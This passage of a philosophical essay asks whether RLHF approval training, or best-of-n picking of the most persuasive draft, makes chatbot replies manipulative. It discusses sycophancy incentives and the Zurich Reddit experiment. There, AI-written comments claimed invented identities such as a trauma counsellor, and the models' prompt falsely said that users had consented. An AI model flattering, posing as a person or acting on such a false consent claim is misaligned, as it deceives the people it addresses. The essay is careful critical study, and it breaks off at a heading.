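# Does training on human approval make a language model's messages manipulative, as picking the most persuasive draft might?

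## How a message's origin could make it manipulative

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers often place somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable choice. Guilt trips and confidence tricks are common examples. Now that many people take advice from chatbots, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether a program can manipulate anyone, given that it may have no intentions. Some of them answer by looking at a message's origin, in particular whether the program produced it because messages like it move people. This raises a problem for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because companies train them on human approval, so what pleased people before seems to have shaped every reply.

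Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. Both get this paragraph, word for word:

> You told him last time that you wouldn't pay again. If you do, he'll learn that you didn't mean it, and you'll face the same decision in the spring. You could offer to sit down with him and go through his bills instead, which would help him without giving him money to spend.

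The first reader's copy came from a model that a company had trained on people's ratings of its replies. The model wrote one reply to the question, and the software sent it. For the second reader, the software collected sixteen drafts and sent only the one that a judging program predicted would be most persuasive. Does either copy's origin make it manipulative?

### Why anyone looks at origin

People judge each other's words partly by their origin, even though the same words have the same effect on readers wherever they came from. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. Klenk doubts that any program reading only the text could reliably distinguish the two. That would require knowing the motive behind the sentence or how it came about.

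Some accounts of manipulation require that the manipulator intend to affect the target in some way, for instance by tricking them into a false belief or an inappropriate desire. Other accounts require no intention and define manipulation by how the target is influenced, typically by whether the influence bypasses their rational decision-making.

Software poses a problem for accounts on which manipulation requires intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows people extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are appalled but keep watching. The engineer foresaw none of this and the algorithm has no intentions,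 yet it seems to have manipulated at least the appalled viewers. Klenk gives a more everyday example, in which a website owner switches on a tool that tests several page designs on visitors and automatically installs whichever one "wins". The winning design may trick people into buying, and the owner may never have looked at it.

The loan advice is a hard case for these accounts too. Nobody meant anything in particular by the first copy. The operator behind the second copy did want persuasive replies, but wanting to persuade someone isn't the same as wanting to trick them, and the operator may never have read the paragraph.

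If we dropped intention and defined manipulation only by the kind of influence, the definition would cover too much. *Manipulative Machines* (Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, 2022) gives the example of a streak of mud that Jane mistakes for a crack in the pavement. The mud misleads and frightens her, but it does not manipulate her. The Cardiff University essay, which restates the same view for a general audience, uses a person instead of mud. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without going through his reason, but has not manipulated him.

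Nothing put the mud on the pavement, or kept it there, because of its effect on passers-by. Suppose instead that a machine sprays marks on pavements at random and repeats whichever marks make people swerve towards a shop door. Jane sees an identical streak made by this machine and gets the same fright. No one intended the mark or knows why it works, but it is much less odd to say that she has been manipulated than it was with the mud. This is the intuition behind the condition that Pepp and colleagues add, that a manipulative feature must be there partly because it tends to influence people in this way.

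On a *causal-history account*, whether a message is manipulative depends at least partly on why it was produced, not only on its content or its effect on the reader. Klenk's proposal is one such account. Klenk counts an influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means. An aim in this sense need not involve a mind, since a "watch next video" button can have the function of keeping people watching regardless of what anyone intended.

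In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that an incentive to manipulate is not strictly necessary for manipulation. An AI system with random settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, behave in a maximally manipulative way, although nothing in its training had rewarded it for doing so. A defender of causal-history accounts will presumably answer that such output only resembles manipulation by chance. But the researchers also worry that a definition without any notion of intent would be too lax, because it would count harmful behaviour that a system stumbled into once, while trying things out, and did not repeat.

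*Selection for effect* is any process that keeps or strengthens messages, or dispositions to produce them, because of how people respond to them. The pavement machine does this with marks. *Taint* is whatever in a message's origin makes it manipulative, or a candidate for being so, on a causal-history account. Origin alone is usually not enough to make a message manipulative. Pepp and colleagues also require that the influence tend to bypass rational decision-making, so a draft chosen over fifteen others because it laid out the evidence clearly could have a suspect history and still not manipulate anyone. Taint also doesn't imply that the advice is false or harmful, and the paragraph about the brother might be the best thing either reader could hear.

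### How a chat model is made

Whether the first copy has the wrong kind of history depends on what training does. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In *pretraining*, developers set the probabilities by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. Nobody scores replies at this stage, but the text includes novels and internet arguments in which people manipulate each other, and Carroll and colleagues note that a model can learn to write manipulatively just by imitating it.

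A pretrained model can continue text, but that doesn't make it a dependable adviser. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. It starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate a chosen set of example texts, in this case ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. OpenAI says it considers several things when deciding what to reward, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

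There are too many practice replies for people to rate them all, so developers collect a smaller number of human judgements, often about which of two replies is better, and train a second model to predict them. This *reward model* then scores the practice replies. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Engineers call the trained model a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. For comparison, they keep a *reference model*, which is the model as it was before the training stage under discussion.

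Training is over by the time the first reader asks about the brother. The model samples one reply and the software sends it. No reward model scores that reply, and quite possibly no person or program rated it during training. The raters judged other replies to other questions, and their judgements affect the reader only through the changes they made to the model's probabilities.

### Where selection for effect can enter

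Selection for effect can enter this process through the choice of training examples. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common technique called rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on only the top scorers. The training step is imitation, as in SFT, so any selection happens earlier, when the developer decides which texts the model will imitate.

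The more familiar route is the reward. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever raises its score, and developers can base that score on almost anything. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models already in public use, describes a reward that consists mainly of a preference model but also includes several models trained on real interactions with the product to predict how users will behave.

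Ranking happens after training, when the model is already in use. In *best-of-n* sampling, the software generates *n* candidate replies, scores them and sends only the top one. Lambert stresses that this doesn't change the underlying model, and adds that related methods are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each answer. This method produced the second reader's paragraph and the replies in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a University of Zurich experiment that generated sixteen drafts of each reply and posted the top-ranked one on Reddit.

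Selection can also act on whole models, which is coarser than selecting individual replies. Before a launch, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage patterns, among other things. It may never release a model that people dislike.

### Approval, engagement and persuasion

"How people respond" covers quite different things, and it matters which of them a developer selects for.

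An *approval signal* is a good rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained with an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ChatGPT users give to replies. A reply can win approval without influencing the person, since people often approve of an answer that changes nothing for them. But Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF, unless constrained, probably gives a model an incentive to win the raters' approval by any means available. They suggest that an authoritative tone might be one such means when the answer is wrong.

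An *engagement signal* is a user's continued use of a product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a Chai Research app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained a reward model on users' conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it at all. They then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several drafts, as a quick first step before trying reinforcement learning.

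A *persuasion signal* is a measured change of mind or behaviour. One example is the "delta" on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that the Zurich researchers used, where people post an opinion and award a delta to any comment that shifts it. For one group of posts, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned a delta. Klenk, writing at the start of 2024, treated fine-tuning for effective influence as something for the future, but it happened soon afterwards.

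Training on approval can overlap with training on engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) focuses on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, which seems a clear sign of approval. But the heart was chosen over other signals partly because it correlates with users staying on or coming back. A developer who rewards hearts for that reason is using approval as a proxy for engagement.

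The two copies of the loan advice differ in two ways: the signal used, and the stage at which it was applied. The first came from a model rewarded for approval during training, while the second was chosen from a set of drafts because it ranked as the most persuasive. Somebody who finds only the second copy suspect might be reacting to either difference. To separate them, one would have to hold the signal fixed by comparing a model that developers rewarded for persuading people with a process that picks the most persuasive draft. The second copy was probably shaped by approval too, because the model that wrote the drafts would normally be an approval-trained chat model.

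There are three main views on what taints a message. The *inheritance view* holds that selection for effect in training taints every later output, so both readers have a tainted paragraph. The *message-choice view* holds that a message is tainted only if it was itself chosen for its effect, so the first copy is untainted and the second may be tainted. The *difference view* holds that a message is tainted to the extent that selection for effect made it more likely, so judging either copy requires knowing how likely the paragraph would have been without that selection.

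## The view that every output of an approval-trained model is tainted

On the inheritance view, the first reader's paragraph about the brother is tainted, even though nobody rated it or predicted its effect, because the model that wrote it was trained by rewarding earlier replies for pleasing people. Neither Pepp and colleagues nor Klenk argues for this view, and Klenk treats something close to it as a danger for theories of manipulation. But most of its premises come from their accounts, and the rest come from Ruth Millikan's work on biological functions.

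### Effects on people like the reader

Pepp and colleagues hold that a behaviour can manipulate someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence that person, or "other entities relevantly like" them, in the way it does.

The words about other entities are needed to cover first encounters. Suppose Jane is the first person to pass a streak that the pavement machine has just sprayed. This streak has never made anyone swerve, and nothing about Jane affected the machine, which sprayed it because similar marks had made other pedestrians swerve. If only effects on the same person counted, the machine couldn't manipulate anyone on their first encounter with it. That would be odd, since a con artist who has practised a story on ten strangers is still manipulating the eleventh when he tells it again.

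The same words link the first reader to the raters. Suppose that during training, some of the model's answers to other people's questions took a side, named a likely consequence and offered something practical to do instead, and that the raters liked that manner. The model then became more likely to write that way. A model uses the same numerical settings for all its replies, so the change also affected its answers to questions that no rater ever saw. When the first reader asked about the brother, the model answered in this manner partly because the raters had liked it. If the raters are relevantly like the reader, the paragraph meets the condition, even though nobody had read it before. The condition requires only a partial explanation, so a small contribution from the raters is enough.

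But the raters may differ from the reader in ways that matter. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question has no brother to worry about and no money at stake. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up on replies to their own questions are much more like the reader.

The influence that training favoured also has to be the influence under suspicion. High ratings show that earlier replies tended to make people think well of them, not that they changed what people did with their money. So approval training supports, at most, a suspicion that the paragraph is there because it makes readers feel well advised. The claim that it manipulated the reader into refusing the loan needs further evidence, such as evidence that raters approved of replies because those replies had changed their minds. That evidence isn't needed for a model trained on r/ChangeMyView comments that had earned a delta,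 which users award to comments that change their view, because that training did favour changing people's minds.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's criterion leads to a harsher verdict. Under it, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect but isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk calls such influence a kind of negligence and compares it to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

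On this account, a message with good content can still be manipulative. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses the philosopher Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. To Klenk, she still seems to be manipulating the voters. The loan paragraph also gives its reader reasons, and it could be manipulative in the same way.

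Unlike a politician who doesn't care about reasons, a chatbot may not care about anything at all. Klenk addresses this by reading aims as functions. For example, some websites make it very hard to cancel a subscription, and the function of that design is to lock customers in, whether or not anyone can trace it to a particular person's intention. Similarly, YouTube's "watch next" system does not check whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch.

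Training purely on approval looks similar to picking the most persuasive draft. Each update depends on the score a reply received. If a flattering reply and a well-argued one get the same score, training strengthens both equally, unless the developer separately rewards good reasoning. The replies therefore have the function of affecting people, and they aren't explained by whether they reveal reasons. Klenk offers this criterion as sufficient to identify manipulation, so meeting it would be enough to call the replies manipulative.

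Klenk didn't draw this conclusion about ChatGPT in early 2024, perhaps partly because of a mistake about how it worked. Klenk wrote that applications like ChatGPT were "not yet capable" of fine-tuning their output towards goals other than predicting text. But RLHF was already in use. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) had named ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as models that relied on it, and Klenk describes the method later in the same article. Klenk may have meant only that a chatbot couldn't adjust itself to influence the person it was talking to, which is a different claim.

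The correction strengthens the case for inheritance. A model that only predicts text doesn't have the function of affecting the reader, so it doesn't meet the first half of Klenk's criterion, however unreliable its statements are. RLHF can give it that function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) uses Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and is now a toy, to illustrate that a thing's function can change. Similarly, a text predictor can gain a new function when developers train it to satisfy users or to sound agreeable.

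### How a new message can inherit a function

A critic could accept all this but deny that it applies to the paragraph. Perhaps the model or a certain manner of writing has the function of pleasing people, but a paragraph that nobody had written before has no function of its own.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defines a thing's function by its history instead of by what it can do now. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, which helps explain why this one exists. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. But if molecules happened to come together as an exact double of you, the thing in its chest would have no function, because it would lack that history.

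Roughly, Millikan says a thing can have a *proper function* in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things that did some job, and exist partly because they did it. Or it can be the product of a device that normally does its own job by making things of this sort, in which case it inherits a *derived proper function* from the device.

Chameleons show why the second way is needed. Millikan supposes that the mechanism in a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On an unusual surface, the skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out two conditions for this. The producer must perform one function by first performing another, as the skin mechanism hides the animal by first making a pattern,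 and it must have made the product in something close to the normal way. The pattern then inherits the function of hiding. Similarly, the mechanism behind a bee's dance has the function of bringing in nectar and does this by producing dances, so a dance that sends other bees south-east has the function of bringing in nectar too, even if no bee has danced it before.

On Millikan's theory, which covers learned behaviours and artefacts as well as organs, training could plausibly give a chat model the function of winning approval. If it did, each reply would inherit the function of winning the reader's approval, even if the reader hated it, because the model wins approval by producing replies that suit the prompt. Because the function comes from the model and not from the wording, every reply the model writes in the normal way would have it, including those nobody would think to complain about.

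### Tracing a reply to somebody's choice

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that some person's choice always lies behind a model's message, even when no person chose the message itself. Machine learning can't begin until somebody specifies an objective, meaning the quantity that training will increase or reduce. Predicting the next word is one such objective, and scoring well with human raters is another. Using one model to produce rewards for another adds a step but doesn't remove the human choice. According to Hilbert, only a system that could replace its own objective with goals that didn't derive from any human input would remove it, and no existing system can do that. If a company decided that people's approval would determine how its model writes, that decision lies behind the loan paragraph, whether or not anyone read it.

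Hilbert is writing about legal responsibility, and the argument applies only partly to manipulation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, also learned from an objective that people set, but nobody thinks its predictions are manipulative. We can hold someone responsible for setting an objective, but any suspicion of manipulation has to come from what the objective was.

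Hilbert also distinguishes between outputs. The maker of a die that can only land one way knows the result in advance, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. Its makers remain responsible for the odds, but their responsibility for a particular harmful reply depends on how specifically they intended it and how foreseeable that kind of harm was. This is hard to reconcile with the view that every reply is equally tainted.

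### A suspect history is not a verdict

Even if the argument from Pepp and colleagues' condition succeeded, it wouldn't show that the loan paragraph manipulates anyone. Their condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, since the influence must also tend to bypass rational decision-making. The paragraph predicts what the brother will learn from a second loan, then suggests an alternative. The reader can check that prediction against what they know of him.

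Suppose the same model had written, "You're a generous person, and generous people know when they've done enough." That reply would come from the same approval training, but it works by flattery and gives the reader almost nothing to think about. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the inheritance argument means that both replies could count as manipulative, but whether each one does depends on this difference in how they work.

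Klenk's criterion has no second test of this kind, so a defender of the inheritance view who relies on it can conclude that both replies are manipulative. But that conclusion depends on the claim that training did not favour replies even partly because they revealed reasons.

### Did the raters reward truth?

People often approve of an answer because it is true. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses Millikan's theory to defend a much more favorable view of chatbots. It argues that language models have the proper function of producing true sentences relevant to people's queries, because designers built them to do this. If replies inherit the functions of the models that write them, the loan paragraph has the function of telling the reader something true and relevant.

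*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at training instead of the designers' intentions. It draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped to establish it. Pretraining establishes a habit of producing likely words, whether or not they are true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be a successful prediction. RLHF is different because raters judge what an answer means, so it can strengthen answers for being true and appropriate.

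The paper draws a comparison with frogs, which snap at small black things that fly past. The habit lasted because most of those things were flies, which fed the frogs, so its function is to catch food, not small black things. Perhaps approval is a sign of what matters, as a fly's blackness is a sign of food.

But the two cases differ in a way that favours the inheritance view. Black pellets don't feed frogs, so they never helped to establish the habit, whereas a false answer that a rater likes helps to establish a model's habits as much as a true answer with the same score. Truth explains the reward only where raters can recognise and prefer it. They can usually do that for simple arithmetic, but they can't check what somebody's brother would learn from a second loan, so a reply's tone and apparent good sense probably count for more when they judge such advice. The function that a reply inherits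 may therefore vary with the subject, even within one model.

Roloff discusses a biological parallel to a developer who wants truthful answers but accidentally rewards flattery. Normally, an animal's brain releases dopamine when the animal does something beneficial, which strengthens the neural connections behind that behaviour. Nicotine and alcohol trigger the release directly, so they strengthen drug-taking without any benefit to the animal. The philosophers Justin Garson and David Papineau say that the strengthened connections have acquired the function of getting more of the drug. Roloff argues that the connections still inherit functions from the learning system that evolved to reinforce beneficial behaviour, even though something went wrong in their production. Roloff allows that they might also have the kind of function Garson and Papineau describe.

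Under Roloff's approach, a developer could describe a chatbot's flattering reply as defective honest advice. Under Garson and Papineau's approach, the reply's function would be to flatter. The reward given in training seems more relevant to judging manipulation than the one the developer had in mind. In Cardiff University's example, the imaginary engineer wanted only to interest people, but we wouldn't call the extremist propaganda a defective attempt at harmless entertainment.

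A reply could easily have two functions at once, to inform the reader and to please them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also starts from Millikan but looks at the words themselves. People keep using a word because it has done some communicative job in the past, and a model's outputs can belong to the same line of descent. So in the paragraph warning that the brother will "learn that you didn't mean it", those words may have the function of conveying a warning, whatever else the raters liked about such replies. Klenk's criterion is whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of means, and for a reply with both functions, that aim may partly explain it.

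### People who learn from applause

Approval shapes human speech too. Parents praise children for saying thank you, and teachers repeat the explanations that earlier classes responded well to. Hilbert compares the choice of an objective to parents' basic choices about language and values, and the next stage of training to the rewards, corrections and discipline of an upbringing. Hilbert uses the comparison to argue that the law already has ways to assign responsibility in such cases. But it also creates a problem for the inheritance view, because if a history of rewards taints everything a chatbot writes, it should taint nearly everything people say.

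A defender can reply that some people's speech does deserve the complaint. Pepp and colleagues describe a man called Neal, who seeks other people's approval and manipulates them without trying to. If Neal is manipulative, a person can manipulate others without planning to, through habits that approval has built up. A chatbot might resemble Neal, and its lack of intentions wouldn't show that it isn't manipulative.

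The example doesn't show that every output is tainted. Suppose Neal gives a stranger directions to the station. His need for approval may explain why he was so eager to help, but the directions aren't manipulative. Most other people also grew up with praise and enjoy it, so if a history of approval were enough to make someone manipulative, Neal wouldn't stand out.

Perhaps chatbots are a worse case than people because approval has more influence on what chatbots write. Most people say things partly because they believe them, and they can notice that they are trying to please and stop. A trained model need not do anything comparable when it writes a reply. This worry is reasonable, but it is about the degree of influence, and a model's replies also depend heavily on the human text it learned from. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) described a model after RLHF as still a model of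 how words are distributed in human language, only "slightly skewed". The skew may well be larger in more recent models, but it will still affect some replies much more than others, so it is a mistake to treat them all as equally tainted.

### Does the view prove too much?

Klenk sees the same danger for the indifference criterion. Generative AI might turn out to be "necessarily manipulative", which Klenk says would be unhelpful because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses. If every message from a chatbot is manipulative, the word no longer distinguishes careful advice from a sales pitch tuned to customers' weaknesses. Klenk leaves this problem open. Klenk separately suggests detecting indifference by comparing the output with what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This test fits the difference view better than the inheritance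 view.

A defender could accept that every message is tainted and use other conditions to identify the manipulative ones, as Pepp and colleagues' account allows. This avoids the absurd result, but we would then learn very little about a particular message from knowing that it is tainted. We would learn only that a company had trained the model on approval, which is true of nearly every popular chatbot.

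The view also implies, more strangely, that one model's outputs can be tainted when an identical model's are not. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, considers a pretrained model that goes through training on human feedback without changing at all, perhaps because its replies were already as good as the training could make them. The models before and after training are then identical, but only one has been through feedback training. Søgaard raises this case against the theory that only feedback-trained chatbots can refer to things in the world, since the theory would have to treat the two models differently. The inheritance view would have to do the same, even though both models would give the first reader the same paragraph with the same probability.

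Defenders of causal-history accounts are used to this kind of objection. Millikan accepts that your accidental double's heart has no function, and anyone who distinguishes the pavement machine's streak from ordinary mud has already agreed that identical things can deserve different descriptions. But the machine's streak wouldn't be there if similar marks hadn't worked on other people, whereas the unchanged model would be the same even if nobody had ever rated it.

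The remaining answer is that good ratings may be part of the reason the model stayed the same, since bad ratings would have changed it, and that selection for effect includes keeping a disposition as well as strengthening one. But this answer is hard to accept. It implies that if a developer tests a model on some users and releases it unchanged because they like it, the test alone taints everything the model goes on to write.

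## The view that only choosing the message itself taints it

On the message-choice view, only the second of the two readers who asked about lending money to a brother got a tainted message, even though both got the same paragraph. The software picked the second reader's copy from sixteen drafts as the most persuasive, whereas the first reader's copy was never compared with an alternative. Approval training made the model more likely to write in a pleasing way, but on this view that is background, like a speaker's upbringing.

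On this view, a message is tainted only if the sender ranks alternatives by their expected effect and uses the ranking to decide what to send. A language model could continue each sentence in many ways, but it chooses among them by random draws, and no step in those draws predicts what this reader will do.

If you asked two friends about the loan, one might answer straight away, in a reassuring manner she picked up because people always liked it. The other might write sixteen text messages, send the one she thought most likely to stop you lending the money, and delete the rest. You would probably want to know what the second friend was trying to do, even if both sent the same words.

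### Accounts that look at the choice of means

Nobody seems to have defended the view in exactly these words, but parts of it appear in several philosophers' accounts of manipulation. Robert Noggle says, roughly, that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks they should meet. This places the fault in a particular act and its aim, which fits the message-choice view. But his account would not count the second copy as manipulative if the operator thought the advice was sound and wanted the reader to accept it for good reasons.

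Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) includes a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. The students manipulated Skinner, because they gave and withheld attention for its effect on him. His new habit arose because it won their attention, but it would be odd to say that he manipulated them by standing in the hallway. A model trained on ratings is in Skinner's position, except that the students knew they were shaping his behaviour, while people who press thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply usually don't realise they are shaping the model's. Still, an audience's rewards can shape how someone behaves towards it without making the behaviour manipulative.

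Marcia Baron's 2014 essay on the manipulator's state of mind has *mens rea*, the criminal-law term for a guilty mind, in its title. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk cites the essay for the suggestion that people can manipulate others unintentionally, or at least unconsciously. Someone may sulk until they get their way without having planned to.

Klenk judges whether influence is manipulative entirely by why the influencer chose the method. The main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person. Suppose a political campaign uses generative AI to make an advertisement showing "foreign"-looking people, and picks those images because it expects them to stir up xenophobia. Klenk counts this as manipulative because of the campaign's reason for picking the images.

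In a gentler example, a school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager isn't trying to make anyone choose badly, so Noggle's account doesn't easily explain why this would be manipulative. Klenk thinks it is still arguably manipulation, because the manager chose the arrangement for its effect and not to show pupils why they should eat salad. An operator who sends the most persuasive of sixteen drafts of good loan advice does much the same thing.

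The inheritance view and the message-choice view both draw on Klenk, but the message-choice view relies only on the question of why the sender used this means instead of another.

### Choosing without anyone who means to trick

No person compared the sixteen drafts of the loan advice, so if people alone could choose in the relevant sense, the second copy would be as untainted as the first.

Automated A/B testing, which Klenk uses as a case of unintended manipulation, suggests that this view is too narrow. In Deceptive Design's *The rise of deceptive patterns*, the designer Harry Brignull describes a shop with two versions of a page, one with a notice that twenty other people are looking at the item and one with a notice that only two are left. Software shows each version to a random sample of visitors and records which produced more purchases. It doesn't measure which version was better for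 the customer. Brignull says that deceptive designs typically beat neutral ones in such tests, partly because they can still trick customers they fail to persuade. A page might persuade some people with its text, then catch others with a pre-ticked box they don't notice.

The person running the test needn't see any of this. Facebook and Google let advertisers load several versions of an advertisement and have the tool select the winner, according to Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*. The advertiser may not have wanted to trick anyone, but customers see the winning version because it influenced people more than the others did. So the message-choice view should count any procedure that compares alternatives and picks one by its expected or measured effect as choosing the message.

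Under this broader definition, A/B testing closely resembles training, because both use earlier people's reactions to shape what later people see. But an A/B test picks the exact page that later visitors will get, whereas training changes the probabilities of replies that the model hasn't written yet. The view depends on that difference mattering morally, even though a developer might be able to train a model to write the winning draft on its first try.

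### The Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich researchers ran their experiment on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. Their software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to a hundred of the person's earlier posts and comments. The third condition used the model fine-tuned on comments that had earned a delta.

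In every condition, the software produced sixteen drafts and an AI judge compared them in a four-round knockout tournament. The team's abstract doesn't state the judge's criterion, though the experiment aimed to persuade. A researcher checked the comments for harmful or unethical content, and an account posted each winning draft after a delay, typically about fifteen minutes.

| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
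|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human comments | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The AI figures are based on 478 observations. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but excluded any that the posters later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives wider totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or just under 8%, so the success rate depends a good deal on which comments one counts.

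These results don't show how much choosing the most persuasive draft adds, because every condition used the tournament. To measure that, the researchers would have had to post a randomly picked draft under some of the posts. The gap between 0.168 and 0.027 could come mostly from the models' ability to argue, and the tournament might have added a lot or almost nothing.

The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the generic condition, even though it was trained on persuasive comments and its drafts went through the same tournament. But the fine-tuned model was a version of GPT-4o, while the generic drafts came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the result doesn't show that such training makes a model less persuasive. On the message-choice view, the comments in all three conditions are tainted in the same way, however well they worked.

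### Concealment was a separate wrong

The experiment caused an outcry, mostly for other reasons. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know that an AI was writing to them. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. According to The Decoder, they falsely told the models in their prompt that the users had given informed consent, so "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

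These deceptions were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the posted comments. About 43% claimed a personal or professional identity, and about 65% appealed to first-hand experience. The public archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment. It also omits the drafts that weren't posted, so readers can't tell from it whether the tournament favoured drafts with invented pasts over more candid ones.

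An AI account that wrote only one draft would still have deceived people by claiming to be a trauma counsellor. Researchers could also select the most persuasive of sixteen AI drafts without concealing anything, by telling willing volunteers that this was what they were about to read. Someone who finds the Zurich comments manipulative but wouldn't object to this open version is probably objecting to the lying.

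### What if the judge is bad at its job?

An AI judge can only predict what will persuade people, and it may predict badly. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on older replies from r/ChangeMyView, half of which had earned a delta. Each model played the original poster and decided whether a reply had changed its view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the human posters, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

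The Zurich judge may have done better than these models, since it compared drafts of replies to the same post, while they judged each reply alone. But if it did no better than chance, the comments it picked were, on average, no more persuasive than the drafts it rejected.

On the message-choice view, these messages would still be tainted, because the sender picked them for an expected effect. A con artist who picks the wrong story is still trying to con you. Pepp and colleagues' condition gives a different answer. It requires that the influence occur partly because it really does tend to affect people in that way. If a draft won only because it suited an AI's taste, winning doesn't make it meet that condition. The message-choice view depends on the purpose of the selection, so it can count a message as tainted even if selection made it no more powerful.

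### The draft that the software would have sent anyway

Suppose that without a tournament, the software would have sent its first draft. If all sixteen drafts are equally likely to win, the first one wins one time in sixteen, which would be about 30 of the 478 comments in the Zurich experiment. (The real odds may have differed, since the judge could have picked one model's drafts more often than another's.) In those 30 or so cases, the person who posted would have read the same words without a tournament.

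It seems strange to say that a selection that changed nothing could taint such a message. A similar objection, about the model that feedback training left unchanged, was a problem for the inheritance view.

A better reply is that a procedure can be wrong even when it doesn't change the result. A building inspector who takes a bribe to pass a house that would have passed anyway is still corrupt, even though the house is safe and the buyer has lost nothing. Likewise, the software ran the same tournament in all 478 cases, and it would have discarded the first draft if another had scored higher. Klenk's test supports the same conclusion, because the software would have sent the first draft even if it had revealed no reasons, as long as it scored highest.

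This reply seems right if the question is whether the sender acted manipulatively. But the buyer of the house wants to know whether the bribe affected the house, and a reader might similarly want to know whether selection changed the advice. In one case in sixteen it didn't, though it may not be possible to tell which cases those are. If the software writes all its drafts at once, there may be no fact about which one it would otherwise have sent.

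The number of drafts is a further problem for the message-choice view. With two equally promising drafts, the software would have sent the winner half the time even without selecting for persuasiveness. With a thousand, it would almost never have sent it. Yet on this view both winners are tainted, and nothing in the view makes one more tainted than the other. Klenk accepts that manipulation is all or nothing, and lets its wrongness vary with the context. That may be fine for judging senders. But if people worry about selection because it shifts what they read towards whatever moves them, a choice between two drafts should worry them much less than a choice among a thousand.

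### Sixteen honest drafts

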